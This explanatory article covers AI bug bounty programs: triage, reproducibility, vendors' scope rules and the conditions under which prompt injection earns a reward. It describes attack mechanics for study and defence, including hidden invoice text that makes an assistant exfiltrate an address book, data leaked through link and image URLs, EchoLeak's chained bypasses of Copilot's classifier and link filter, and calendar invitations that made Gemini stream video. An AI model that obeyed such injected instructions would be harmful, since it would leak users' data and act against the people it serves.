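# Bug bounty programs for AI systems: scope, qualifying vulnerabilities and payouts

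## What is a bug bounty program, and what changes when the product is an AI system?

A bug bounty program is a company's standing offer to pay outside researchers who report security flaws in its products. Only reports that meet the company's published rules earn a reward. These rules include the program's scope, meaning which products and kinds of flaw researchers can submit reports about. Software companies ran such programs for websites and operating systems long before ChatGPT. Since 2023, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other AI vendors have extended them to products built on language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

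Bug bounty programs build on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher tells the vendor about a flaw privately so that the vendor can fix it before the details become public. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper about a reporting system for AI flaws, traces this practice back three decades. According to the paper, the practice lacks precedents for many machine learning flaws. The reasons are easier to see after following a vulnerability report unrelated to AI.

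### From discovery to payment

Suppose a researcher testing an online invoicing service changes one digit in a page's address and sees another customer's invoice. Before going further, she reads the vendor's program page to learn whether the site is in scope, which tests the vendor permits, and whether it offers safe harbor (a promise not to take legal action against research that follows the rules).

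Then she writes the report. Many vendors take reports through a platform, a company that runs bounty programs for others. HackerOne and Bugcrowd are two major ones. Bugcrowd's *Submission overview* describes a form with fields for the affected product and web address, the possible damage, the steps for repeating the attack, and a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the attack works.

The next step is triage, in which someone checks whether the report is valid, new, in scope and serious. Bugcrowd's *Engineered Triage Guide* (2023) has the platform's staff first confirm that the report is in scope, then search for an earlier report of the same flaw, and then repeat the researcher's steps. If they cannot reproduce the problem, they ask the researcher for more detail. HackerOne automatically closes a report that waits more than 30 days for such detail, according to its *Report States*.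 HackerOne also keeps a reputation score for each researcher, which rises by 7 points when a vendor resolves a report, and falls by 5 when a report contains no valid, reproducible issue and by 10 when it is spam.

The platform's verdict is provisional, and the vendor checks it. GitLab, which sells software development tools, tells its security staff in its *HackerOne Process* handbook page to "trust but verify" the platform's work. The staff close duplicates, calculate a severity score with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS, a widely used formula), and open a task with a due date for the engineers who will fix the bug. Bugcrowd rates severity on its own scale, from P1, the most critical, to P5.

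A vendor can pay the researcher before fixing the flaw. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* advises clients to reward a submission once they accept it as a valid issue that needs fixing. After the engineers finish the fix, the researcher or the platform tests again, and if the test no longer exposes the other customer's invoice, the vendor marks the report as resolved.

A researcher can be paid for a bug without ever getting permission to publish it. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* let the researcher and the vendor agree on a disclosure date. If the vendor ignores a formal request for 180 days despite regular reminders, the researcher may publish anyway, unless the program's policy forbids it. Asana, which makes project-management software, allows no disclosure at all. Vendors don't always disclose bugs either. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, hijacked AI tools from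 Anthropic, Google and Microsoft and used them to steal access keys. All three companies paid him, but none issued a public advisory, so users of older versions had no warning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*.

### Neighbouring arrangements

A vulnerability disclosure program offers the same kind of channel and rules as a bug bounty program, but doesn't promise money. HackerOne's *VDP vs BBP* compares it to a "see something, say something" notice. CodeAI, for example, has paused its paid bounty but still accepts reports through its disclosure program. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that, of 264 AI vendors, 40% ran a bounty program, 16% ran a disclosure program and 36% had no public channel.

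Some bounty programs are private, which means that only invited researchers can see them and the reports stay confidential. Every program on HackerOne starts this way, mostly to limit the workload. HackerOne's *Private vs. Public Programs* warns that reports can increase five- to tenfold when a program goes public, and suggests that a vendor invite more than 100 researchers and handle at least ten reports before opening the program to everyone.

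In contracted red teaming, the vendor hires particular people to attack a system, often before its release, and pays them whether or not they find anything. A bounty is open-ended and pays for results. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made in July 2023, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), list the two separately. The companies pledged red teaming with independent experts for major releases, and then bounties, contests or prizes for the weaknesses that remain afterward.

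A bug bounty platform publishes the program's rules, brings in researchers who already have accounts, filters out duplicate and invalid reports, and often handles the payments. The vendor still decides what is in scope and how much to pay for a flaw. Large companies often run their own programs without a platform.

### The same prompt can get different answers

If the invoicing service adds an AI assistant to answer customers' questions, and the researcher coaxes it into revealing someone else's invoice, the damage is the same as before. However, triage depends on a second person repeating her steps and getting the same result.

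At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software uses these probabilities to pick one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software should always pick the most likely token, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. Graphics chips carry out many calculations at once, which can change the result even when the input stays the same, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) explains. OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature.

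The size of the effect depends on the model. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on the randomness of attacks on language models, researchers sent each test prompt ten times to two Anthropic models at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5% of the time. Triage doesn't require identical answers, because two differently worded answers can leak the same invoice. An attack that succeeds only sometimes is harder to triage. If it works 30% of the time, a triager who tries it three times has about a one in three chance of never seeing it work (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Ten tries would cut that chance to below 3%. Bugcrowd's *Understanding substates* lists "Not Reproducible" among the grounds for rejection, so the number of attempts can determine whether a real flaw is accepted.

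Averages hide this problem. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* gave GPT-5 the same task three times. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but for 10 of the 43 items the number of valid results changed from run to run. A vendor that measures a model over thousands of prompts may therefore see a stable system even when the one prompt a triager is checking gives different results each time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation on several kinds of chip and found that it hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and matters most for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Attacks that leave the model about as likely to comply as to refuse are thus probably the hardest to confirm.

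### Instructions and data arrive together

The second difficulty resembles an older software problem called SQL injection. Websites often build a database command by pasting a visitor's input into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A visitor who types SQL in place of a name can make the database run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command.

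Language models have no such separation. In September 2022, Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* discussed a translation prompt that Riley Goodside had broken by giving it a text to translate that told the model to ignore its directions and write something else, which it did. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" and hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query, but by April 2023 he thought one would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current design of language models. The NCSC, the British government's cyber security agency, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a model only predicts the next token and has no inherent boundary between data and instruction. It concludes that vendors may never fully stop these attacks.

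In a direct prompt injection, the user types the overriding instructions. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* gives the example of someone telling a chatbot that it is now in debug mode and must reveal its hidden rules. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides the instructions in material that the AI reads for the user. For example, a fraudulent supplier might add white text to a white invoice, telling the assistant to send the customer's address book to an outside account. The customer never sees the text, but the assistant reads it when the customer asks for a summary of the invoice.

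That second attack requires an assistant that can send things. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act for a user. To arrange a meeting, for example, it reads the user's mail, checks a calendar and sends the invitation. In *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta*, an account of how Asana secures its own agents, Prusty (2026) observes that the more agents can do, the more there is to attack. For triage, this means the same hidden sentence may be harmless in one product and serious in another, so a report has to cover the tools the agent can use as well as the wording of the attack.

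### There may be no line of code to fix

The original invoicing flaw arose because a programmer forgot to check who was asking, and another programmer can fix it by adding the check. A model's behaviour comes from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to fit a very large amount of text. No programmer wrote a rule that causes the bad behaviour, so there is no rule to delete. The vendor can retrain the model or put a filter around it, but either may make the behaviour rarer without ending it.

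A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its rules forbid. The best-known early examples were the "DAN" prompts, in which users told ChatGPT to play a character who had no rules. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a citation of a court ruling that never took place. Neither fits the steps above well. HackerOne counts a flaw as resolved when no one can reproduce it, which is hard to establish when users can keep rewording their prompts. Duplicates are also hard to identify. HackerOne may treat several reports as one if a single fix would resolve them all, but if fifty researchers each find a different phrasing that gets round a refusal, it is unclear whether to count one flaw or fifty.

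It can also be unclear who should receive the report. The company that sells an assistant often rents the model from another company and cannot retrain it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that a failure may carry over from one model to others, so several firms may need to help fix it. The paper proposes coordination centres that would send each report to all of them.

On an outcome-based view, which Piao and colleagues contrast with the idea that AI flaws are special, it should not matter that the product is an AI system. A command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives some support for this view. Of more than 140 reports on Google's generative AI products, about one in six led to a mitigation, much the same rate as in its programs generally. But Google's rules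 had already directed jailbreaks and hallucinations elsewhere, so the figure suggests only that ordinary triage can handle AI flaws with a conventional security impact. It is weak evidence about other AI flaws.

### The first AI rules, 2018–2023

The earliest AI rule that Piao and colleagues found in a vendor's policy dates from December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty program. They date the first inclusion of AI to 2020, when they say Asana added a note on prompt injection. That date is doubtful because they give it as June in one place and March in another, and both are more than two years before Willison proposed the term "prompt injection". Asana's note is undated and accepts prompt injection reports only if the manipulation has a measurable security impact on the company.

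OpenAI opened its program on 11 April 2023, a little over four months after it released ChatGPT, with Bugcrowd managing submissions and rewards (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI had recently patched a bug that may have exposed some users' payment details. SC Media reported that one Bugcrowd researcher had publicly offered to help find such problems if the company paid for them. In The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, Bugcrowd described the first response as "noisy", with many newcomers who were not yet finding critical flaws.

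The program covered OpenAI's software but largely excluded the behaviour of its models. OpenAI sent jailbreaks and other model safety issues to a separate, unpaid form because it said they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The program made an exception, quoted by TechTarget at the launch, for model outputs with a directly verifiable security impact on a service in scope. Others wanted to pay for reports of safety problems too. *AI Safety Bounties*, a proposal written in the first half of 2023, suggested open contests with a panel of judges, or private invitations to trusted researchers.

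Under the White House commitments of July 2023, companies could set up a new program or add AI systems to an existing bounty program. In October, Microsoft (2023) opened a dedicated AI program after running an invitation-only research challenge and revising its severity ratings. The program first covered the AI features of the Bing search engine. On 26 October, Google (2023) published AI criteria for its existing program. Google agreed to reward reports of prompt injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account, and reports of theft of a confidential model's exact weights. It directed reports of jailbreaks and hallucinations in a user's own session to a separate channel outside the reward program.

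## What makes an AI flaw a qualifying vulnerability?

Five conditions for a qualifying flaw recur in vendors' rules, although no vendor publishes exactly this list. The flaw must harm someone other than the tester. It must let an attacker reach data, an account or a permission that belongs to someone else. The vendor must be able to reproduce the flaw and fix it with a specific change, and the tester must be the first to report it. Large vendors leave themselves room to make exceptions.

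### One flaw, changed one fact at a time

To test the fraudulent invoice attack, a researcher opens two accounts of her own with the invoicing service, one as a supplier and one as a customer. As the supplier, she sends the invoice with its hidden request for the customer's address book. As the customer, she asks the assistant to summarize it. In 14 of 20 attempts, the assistant writes the summary and also sends the address book. The vendor could stop this by making the assistant ask before it writes to an address the customer has never used. If nobody has reported the attack before, it meets all five conditions.

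The flaw no longer qualifies if the researcher types the instruction into the customer's chat herself, because she receives only an address book she could already open and nobody else is harmed. Google said it left jailbreaks out of its program in 2023 partly because they typically affect only the user's own session, which makes the damage hard to assess.

If text hidden in an invoice makes an AI assistant write its summary as a limerick, most programs would reject the report, because the summary is useless but no data has left the customer's account and the attacker has gained no more control over it. A harder case is hidden text that makes the assistant put a fraudster's bank details in the summary. The assistant has not exceeded its permissions, but the customer may pay the wrong person. A vendor that looks only for stolen data or unauthorised actions could miss this. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability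 Reward Program Rules*, which applied to AI products until October 2025, would probably have covered it, because they included injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect victims.

The sensitivity of the data also matters. In its undated severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft rates the extraction of another user's input as "Important" when the data is confidential and "Low" when it is general or public. Google (2023) applied a similar test to harmful uses of its AI products, refusing reports of anything that people could already do with other tools, such as getting an answer that is available online.

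Reproducibility is the condition with the clearest numerical threshold. OpenAI (2026) requires that a prompt injection against a user's agent work at least 50% of the time. The invoice attack would meet this requirement with 14 successes in 20 attempts, but not with 5. OpenAI's announcement does not set a number of attempts, however, and with few attempts the result depends heavily on luck. If a triager tries an attack ten times, one that really works 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of failing, and one that really works 40% of the time has about a 37% chance of passing.

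A low success rate also doesn't make an attack harmless. If the fraudster sends the invoice to 1,000 customers and the attack works on a quarter of them, it steals about 250 address books. The threshold is therefore better understood as a limit on what triagers can check than as a measure of danger. Google's staff have said that when an attack fails to repeat, they cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour appears once in a hundred tries. Even a clear video of the attack sometimes isn't enough, because a change in the model's tuning can make the flaw disappear and later reappear.

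How the researcher describes the remedy can also decide whether a flaw qualifies. If she recommends a confirmation step before the assistant emails strangers, the vendor can build it. If she writes that the model is too trusting and needs better training, OpenAI would probably refuse the report. Its safety program requires a clear set of steps or mitigations, and the company told researchers that "we cannot reward requests for general product improvements", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. The confirmation step would leave the model just as easy to fool and would only stop this trick from exposing the customer's address book, but that is enough for most programs.

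Google's abuse rules were looser on this point. They defined an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way. Because such risks are often inherent to the feature, Google asked for protections against exploitation at scale rather than a complete fix. One of its examples was a technique for getting large numbers of fake reviews past Google Maps' detection systems. A report that a single business probably had fake ratings would not qualify.

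Finally, the flaw must be new to the company. Suppose another researcher reported the invoice attack a day earlier, with the hidden text in Spanish. The same confirmation step would block both versions, so the later report would probably count as a duplicate. Google follows a "first reporter wins" rule and also rejects issues its staff already know about. This condition has become harder to meet. Google's *Expanding Transparency*, a policy update from late 2026, reports 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, at a time when researchers use AI agents both to find flaws and to write the reports.

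### What 264 vendors accept and refuse

Piao and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how vendors apply such conditions. They merged product lists for nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research company, into a list of 264 vendors. The sample includes companies that make large models, build applications on them, or supply machine learning tools. It excludes companies that only put a chatbot on their website.

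The researchers then looked for each vendor's reporting rules in the standard files where websites list security contacts, on bounty platforms, and in web search results. They found nothing for 96 vendors (36%). The other 168 each had some kind of document, though 21 of these gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18% of the full sample) mentioned AI flaws in their rules. The share was 48% among companies that provide generative models.

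The researchers extracted 422 passages from those 48 vendors' policies and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently sorted the same random sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One researcher then sorted the rest. The passages contained 140 mentions of specific kinds of flaw, each marked as in scope or out of scope.

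| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined by the security goal it violates** | | |
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| System integrity | 5 | 1 |
| Supply chain (flaws in outside components) | 4 | 1 |
| Authentication | 2 | 0 |
| Resource consumption | 1 | 1 |
| **Defined by the attack on the model** | | |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
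| Data poisoning (planting harmful training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Inference (deducing facts about the training data) | 4 | 1 |
| Adversarial example (an input altered to fool a model) | 4 | 1 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| **Defined by what the product puts out** | | |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Policy violations | 4 | 1 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |
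| Others | 3 | 4 |

Vendors accept 29 of the 32 mentions that name a violated security goal, 40 of the 58 that name an attack on a model, and 25 of the 50 that concern output. Jailbreaks and hallucinations are accepted least often. Harmful output is much closer to an even split between acceptance and rejection than the usual summary that bounty programs don't cover content would suggest.

Prompt injection, perhaps the best-known attack on language models, has only 14 mentions, so most of the 48 vendors that discuss AI flaws don't say whether they accept it. The other 216 vendors don't discuss AI flaws at all, though some may accept them under general security rules. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did not mention AI in its policy when Piao and colleagues read it, yet it had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. A researcher could not have known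 from the policy that Cursor would treat such a report as valid.

Vendors often explain why they exclude an AI flaw. Eight said such flaws had no demonstrable impact, and seven considered the behaviour normal for the product. Skyscanner, the travel search company, called some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Five vendors said the flaws could not be reproduced, and four said the risk was low. GitHub, for example, accepts a low risk to keep its product usable. Only two vendors, including OpenAI, argued that they could not patch the flaw.

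Across the industry, vendors more often refuse AI reports for reasons that also apply to ordinary software, such as the researcher having shown no damage or the product working as intended, than by claiming that nobody can properly repair a model. This is a little surprising, because the repair claim gets much of the attention in debates about AI flaws, and Google and OpenAI have both relied on it.

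Piao and colleagues could not see the scope of private programs, and they may have missed some reporting channels despite repeated checks. Their record of policy changes ends in August 2025, before Google and OpenAI reorganised their programs. The study lists OpenAI among eight vendors that took AI reports only through a separate, unpaid channel, but this is no longer true of OpenAI.

### Four ways to divide the reports

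The largest vendors receive reports about stolen data, hijacked agents, jailbreaks and offensive answers. Each sets its own rules for which reports it pays for and which it handles another way.

Google puts security flaws and abuse risks on one side and content on the other. In October 2025 it moved AI issues out of its abuse program and into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program with a single set of rules. A researcher no longer has to work out whether a flaw is a security or an abuse problem, because one panel considers both reward tables and pays the higher amount. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the outcomes that Google accepts:

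- changes to a victim's account or data
- leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval
- theft of a model's parameters (its weights)
- lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment
- unauthorised use of features on Google's servers
- persistent denial of service
- convincing phishing through web code that an attacker plants on a Google site for other users to see

SecurityWeek also lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope. That exclusion is unlikely to cover every prompt injection, since hidden instructions are an obvious way to change a victim's account.

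Google asks users to report bad content through the feedback buttons inside its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that the buttons record the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is a reasonable argument for sending reports through the buttons, but it doesn't explain why useful reports sent that way should earn nothing.

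Microsoft also separates security flaws from content issues, but sends both to the Microsoft Security Response Center. Security flaws get a severity rating that depends on what an attacker can do to another user and how much that user has to do for the attack to work. Content issues get no rating. Microsoft only decides whether each one is in scope for investigation, based on how detailed the answer is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user obtained it. Being in scope for investigation does not necessarily make an issue eligible for a reward. The content categories include weapons information, election falsehoods and unfair treatment of demographic groups. The center cannot accept reports of child sexual abuse material, which have to go through other forms.

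OpenAI runs two public programs on Bugcrowd. Its Security Bug Bounty, open since April 2023, had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That month OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm without meeting the definition of a security vulnerability. It covers three areas:

- **Agents.** The program accepts attacks in which an outsider's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent, so that it takes a harmful action or leaks sensitive information. It also accepts cases in which an OpenAI agent does something forbidden on OpenAI's own website at scale, and other harmful actions if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. Researchers may test connections made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI systems to outside tools, but must obey the terms of any third party involved.
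- **OpenAI's proprietary information.** Researchers can report outputs that reveal confidential information about a model's reasoning, and flaws that expose other company secrets.
- **Accounts and platform integrity.** This covers ways to get round controls on automated use, manipulate the signals that mark an account as trustworthy, or evade a suspension or ban.

Anything outside these areas may still earn a reward, case by case, if it leads directly to user harm and OpenAI can take "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Jailbreaks are out of scope. If a flaw gives users access to features or data beyond their permissions, it belongs in the Security Bug Bounty.

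The two programs overlap. In the invoice attack, hidden text hijacks an agent, which fits the safety program, but the attacker also obtains data she has no permission to see, which sounds like a security flaw. OpenAI staff can reroute reports between the programs, so a researcher who picks the wrong one should not lose out. Both programs remain active. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company raised the rewards for security flaws and announced short campaigns for newly launched features.

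OpenAI has a third program for jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information. It began as a limited challenge for one model and became permanent in July 2026, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*. Researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement.

Anthropic's safety bounty, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), pays for new universal jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter its models' inputs and outputs. To qualify, a jailbreak must produce detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions that Anthropic shares only with accepted participants. Researchers report conventional security flaws, such as SQL injection or a misconfigured server, through a separate channel under the company's disclosure policy.

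Companies would handle the same report differently. Suppose a researcher finds a technique that makes a chatbot answer almost any question about biological weapons. At Google, she would report it through a feedback button. Microsoft could investigate it as a content issue without giving it a severity rating. OpenAI would reject it from both public programs and consider it only in its biological program, which she would have to join. Anthropic set up its safety program to pay for this sort of jailbreak. It pays even though she has affected only her own session, because an attacker might later use the answers to harm members of the public. Anthropic still requires harm to others, but the attack itself doesn't have to reach someone else's data or account.

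### Does AI need rules of its own?

These arrangements reflect a disagreement about whether to judge AI flaws only by the security property an attack violates (the outcome-based view) or to treat them as special.

The outcome-based view is practical because attack techniques change quickly, and a vendor that pays for reports of data theft does not have to rewrite its rules for each new one. It also saves researchers from arguing about labels. Piao and colleagues compare AI systems with spell-checkers, which nobody expects to stop correcting the grammar of an abusive or false text. So perhaps AI has changed how much harm people expect a vendor to prevent without changing the nature of a security flaw.

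The study's numbers support this view less strongly than they seem to. Vendors accept 91% of flaws defined by a violated security goal, but that is close to true by definition, because a vendor that writes "unauthorised access to customer data" into its rules has already said it wants such reports. Piao and colleagues also suggest that most vendors see no need for AI-specific rules, because 82% have none. But 96 of the 216 vendors without them have no reporting channel for any kind of flaw, so they have not taken a position on AI, and some of the other 120 may just not have written AI rules yet.

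The argument for special rules is that AI flaws can be hard to triage and repair. Some attacks work only sometimes, for example, and some jailbreaks differ only in wording. A general policy gives triagers no guidance on these problems. Piao and colleagues recount an earlier case in which researchers told several vendors that a single invisible change to a text's encoding could disrupt their commercial language models. The researchers got little response, and most of the vendors did not fix the problem at the time. With clear rules, the researchers would at least have known whether the vendors considered it a flaw, even if no fix followed.

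Google and Microsoft, which handle very large numbers of reports, both wrote detailed criteria for AI. OpenAI argued in 2023 that model safety issues did not suit a bounty program, but three years later it opened one for some of them. It kept its earlier reasoning, and still wants issues to have a discrete remedy and still excludes jailbreaks. The product seems to have changed. Unlike a chatbot's rude answer, an agent that can send mail or make purchases gives an attacker something to steal and the vendor something definite to restrict.

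The two views conflict less than they seem to when the flaw has a conventional victim. OpenAI's rule on hijacked agents combines them. The attack must cause a harmful action or leak sensitive information, which is a test of outcome, and it must work half the time, which is a standard of proof for systems that behave unpredictably. For flaws like the invoice attack, this combination looks better than either view alone, because researchers can see what damage to look for and how reliably they have to show it.

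Definitions of a qualifying vulnerability conflict over harm that involves no break-in. If a model gives a stranger detailed help with a biological weapon, it has leaked no customer data and exceeded no permission, so a vendor that looks only at traditional security properties has no reason to pay for the report. The danger may still be far greater than that of a leaked address book. To pay for such reports, a vendor must decide which answers are dangerous and how much detail is too much. Anthropic had to write a set of test questions and a grading rubric to do this. Security teams have far less practice in grading answers about biology than in recognising stolen data, which they have done for decades.

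## When does a prompt injection earn a reward?

A prompt injection usually earns a reward when one person's text makes another person's AI system leak data or take a harmful action. It usually earns nothing when a user overrides the system's instructions in their own chat, or when the injected text changes only what the assistant writes. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI word these rules differently, and the wording matters most when an attack requires some action by the victim.

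### How an email becomes an action

Suppose a user has connected an AI assistant to her mail, calendar and files. An attacker first has to put instructions somewhere the assistant will read them. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrates attacks on Google's Gemini assistants that do this through an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. According to the paper, an attacker needs a laptop, the skills of someone with a bachelor's degree, less than a day of preparation and the victim's email address.

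The attack has no effect until the assistant reads the planted text. When the user asks what she has on this week, the software around the model looks up her events and adds them to the model's input along with her question. If the lookup misses the attacker's event, the attack fails. The event stays in the calendar and may take effect whenever she asks about her schedule, but the attacker can't be sure that it will. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which breaks such attacks into the stages that analysts use to describe malware, calls this kind of persistence "retrieval-dependent".

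Because the model doesn't reliably separate data from instructions, it may then follow instructions in the attacker's text. This affects only the model's output unless that output reaches a tool. The model calls a tool by writing a short structured command, for example to open a web address or send an email, and ordinary software carries out the command with the user's permissions. In the email case, the mail server receives a valid request from a logged-in user, so it would normally accept it.

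An attacker can steal data even if the assistant has no tool for sending messages. Willison (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that injected instructions can make the assistant look up private data and write it into the address of a link. When the victim clicks the link, the browser requests that address from the attacker's server, which records the data. An image can do the same without a click, because browsers normally load images automatically. Willison had already seen attacks of this type in a dozen products. He calls the three conditions that make them possible the "lethal trifecta": the system can read private data, it takes in text from an attacker, and it has some way to send data out. If a system lacks any one of these, an attacker cannot steal data from it this way.

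No vendor would pay for a report that strangers can send email, or that an assistant reads a user's calendar when asked. Vendors' rules differ on injections that only change the model's output, but all three vendors may accept a report if data then leaves the account or a tool does something harmful. A screenshot of an assistant repeating a phrase from a stranger's email is therefore a weak report. It proves that the injection worked, but the researcher still has to find out what else the assistant could have done for the attacker.

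### Direct and indirect injection

Programs generally exclude direct injection and accept indirect injection if it does enough damage. The distinction is a rough test of who is harmed, and it is sometimes wrong. A customer who gets an invoicing service's chatbot to show her a competitor's invoice has used direct injection, but a security team would probably treat the report as an ordinary authorization flaw. The usual fix is for the service to check who is asking before it gives the invoice to the model.

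News reports conflicted on whether Google's October 2025 program covered prompt injections. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* both reported that prompt injections were out of scope, without specifying which kind. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* listed them among the vulnerabilities that the program includes.

Google pays for indirect prompt injection. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples from Google's list of qualifying bugs: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and an injection that summarizes all of the victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a 2026 conference poster by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, describes the program as covering data theft and rogue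 actions "caused by indirect prompt injection".

Both reports made an understandable mistake by grouping prompt injection with jailbreaks as "content-related issues", which Google had told researchers did not suit a reward program. The exclusion applies to direct injection, where a user talks a model out of its rules in her own chat. It doesn't apply to an email that makes a model unlock someone's door, so a researcher who relied on either report might not have submitted a valuable finding.

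### What each vendor requires

The table lists the main conditions in the vendors' rules. It includes Google's 2023 criteria, which are no longer current, to show how Google's approach has changed.

| Rules | What the injection must do | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2023 | Change the state of the victim's account or assets | The victim cannot see the injection |
| Google, October 2025 | Change the victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information | A change must have a clear security impact; a leak must happen without the user's approval |
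| Microsoft, as of June 2026 | Steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | None, but the rating depends on whether the victim has to do anything |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Hijack a victim's agent so that it takes a harmful action or leaks sensitive information | The attack works at least half the time |

Google's 2023 requirement that the injection be invisible makes sense if people can stop the attacks they can see. With an agent, they often can't, because the assistant can act on an attacker's email before the victim opens it. The 2025 wording that TechRadar quotes for Google's top category doesn't mention visibility. It requires a change to the victim's account or data "with a clear security impact".

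The 2023 prompt injection criteria also didn't clearly cover attacks that only read data. An assistant that copies a victim's mail to a stranger, for example, has arguably changed nothing in the victim's account. A researcher could have argued that such a report qualified under Google's general rules for security flaws, which still applied. That argument is no longer needed because Google's 2025 rules have a separate category for leaks of sensitive data.

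Microsoft defines prompt injection as the ability to inject instructions that make a model generate unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". It rates the flaw Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions for that user without any interaction by the victim, and Important if the victim has to click once or more. The stolen-data attack above would therefore be rated Important if the data is hidden in a link that the victim must click, and Critical if it is hidden in an image that loads automatically.

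Microsoft also lists a lesser impact, in which the attacker can only influence or manipulate the output, but as of June 2026 it gives no severity for this. The gap affects reports like the one about a fraudster's bank details in an invoice summary. Microsoft may intend to handle these as content issues, which it doesn't rate, but it doesn't say so. It also doesn't define a "privileged" action. Sending an email counts if the word covers anything the victim's account can do, but many harmful uses of an assistant are excluded if it covers only actions that need special rights, such as an administrator's.

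OpenAI's rule covers only agents, such as its Browser and ChatGPT Agent products. Eligibility depends on how reliably the attack works, not on whether the user has to click anything. An attack that steals mail without a click but works only a quarter of the time would match Microsoft's description of a Critical flaw, although Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. OpenAI's rule for hijacked agents would exclude the same attack.

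### EchoLeak, a clear case

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organization's mail and documents. They named it EchoLeak. An outsider could get the organization's data from Copilot by sending one email to an employee. In their academic case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral call this the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system of this kind.

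Microsoft had already built defences against this kind of attack, including a classifier that looks for injected instructions and a filter that removed suspicious links from Copilot's answers. Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past these and other protections. Each bypass alone might have looked minor in a report, because getting a sentence past the classifier only influences the output, and a link that survives the filter is harmless if it carries no private data. The flaw was Critical because the researchers combined the bypasses into a route from an outsider's email to the outsider's server.

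Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and published an advisory that classified it as critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw also received an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the copy of this entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10. The entry classifies EchoLeak as "command injection". This fits the outcome-based view, since security teams used that category for ordinary software long before AI assistants existed. Advisories and CVE entries record a flaw's severity but not what the vendor paid for it.

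### The calendar invitations

The attacks in *Invitation Is All You Need!* are harder to classify under the rules, although they would probably alarm most users more. In one demonstration, the researchers put instructions in the title of a calendar event and shared the event with the victim. The victim asked the Gemini-powered assistant about her calendar. Later, when she typed an ordinary thank-you, the assistant opened a video call, and her device began streaming video of her. *The Promptware Kill Chain* classifies the attack as spyware.

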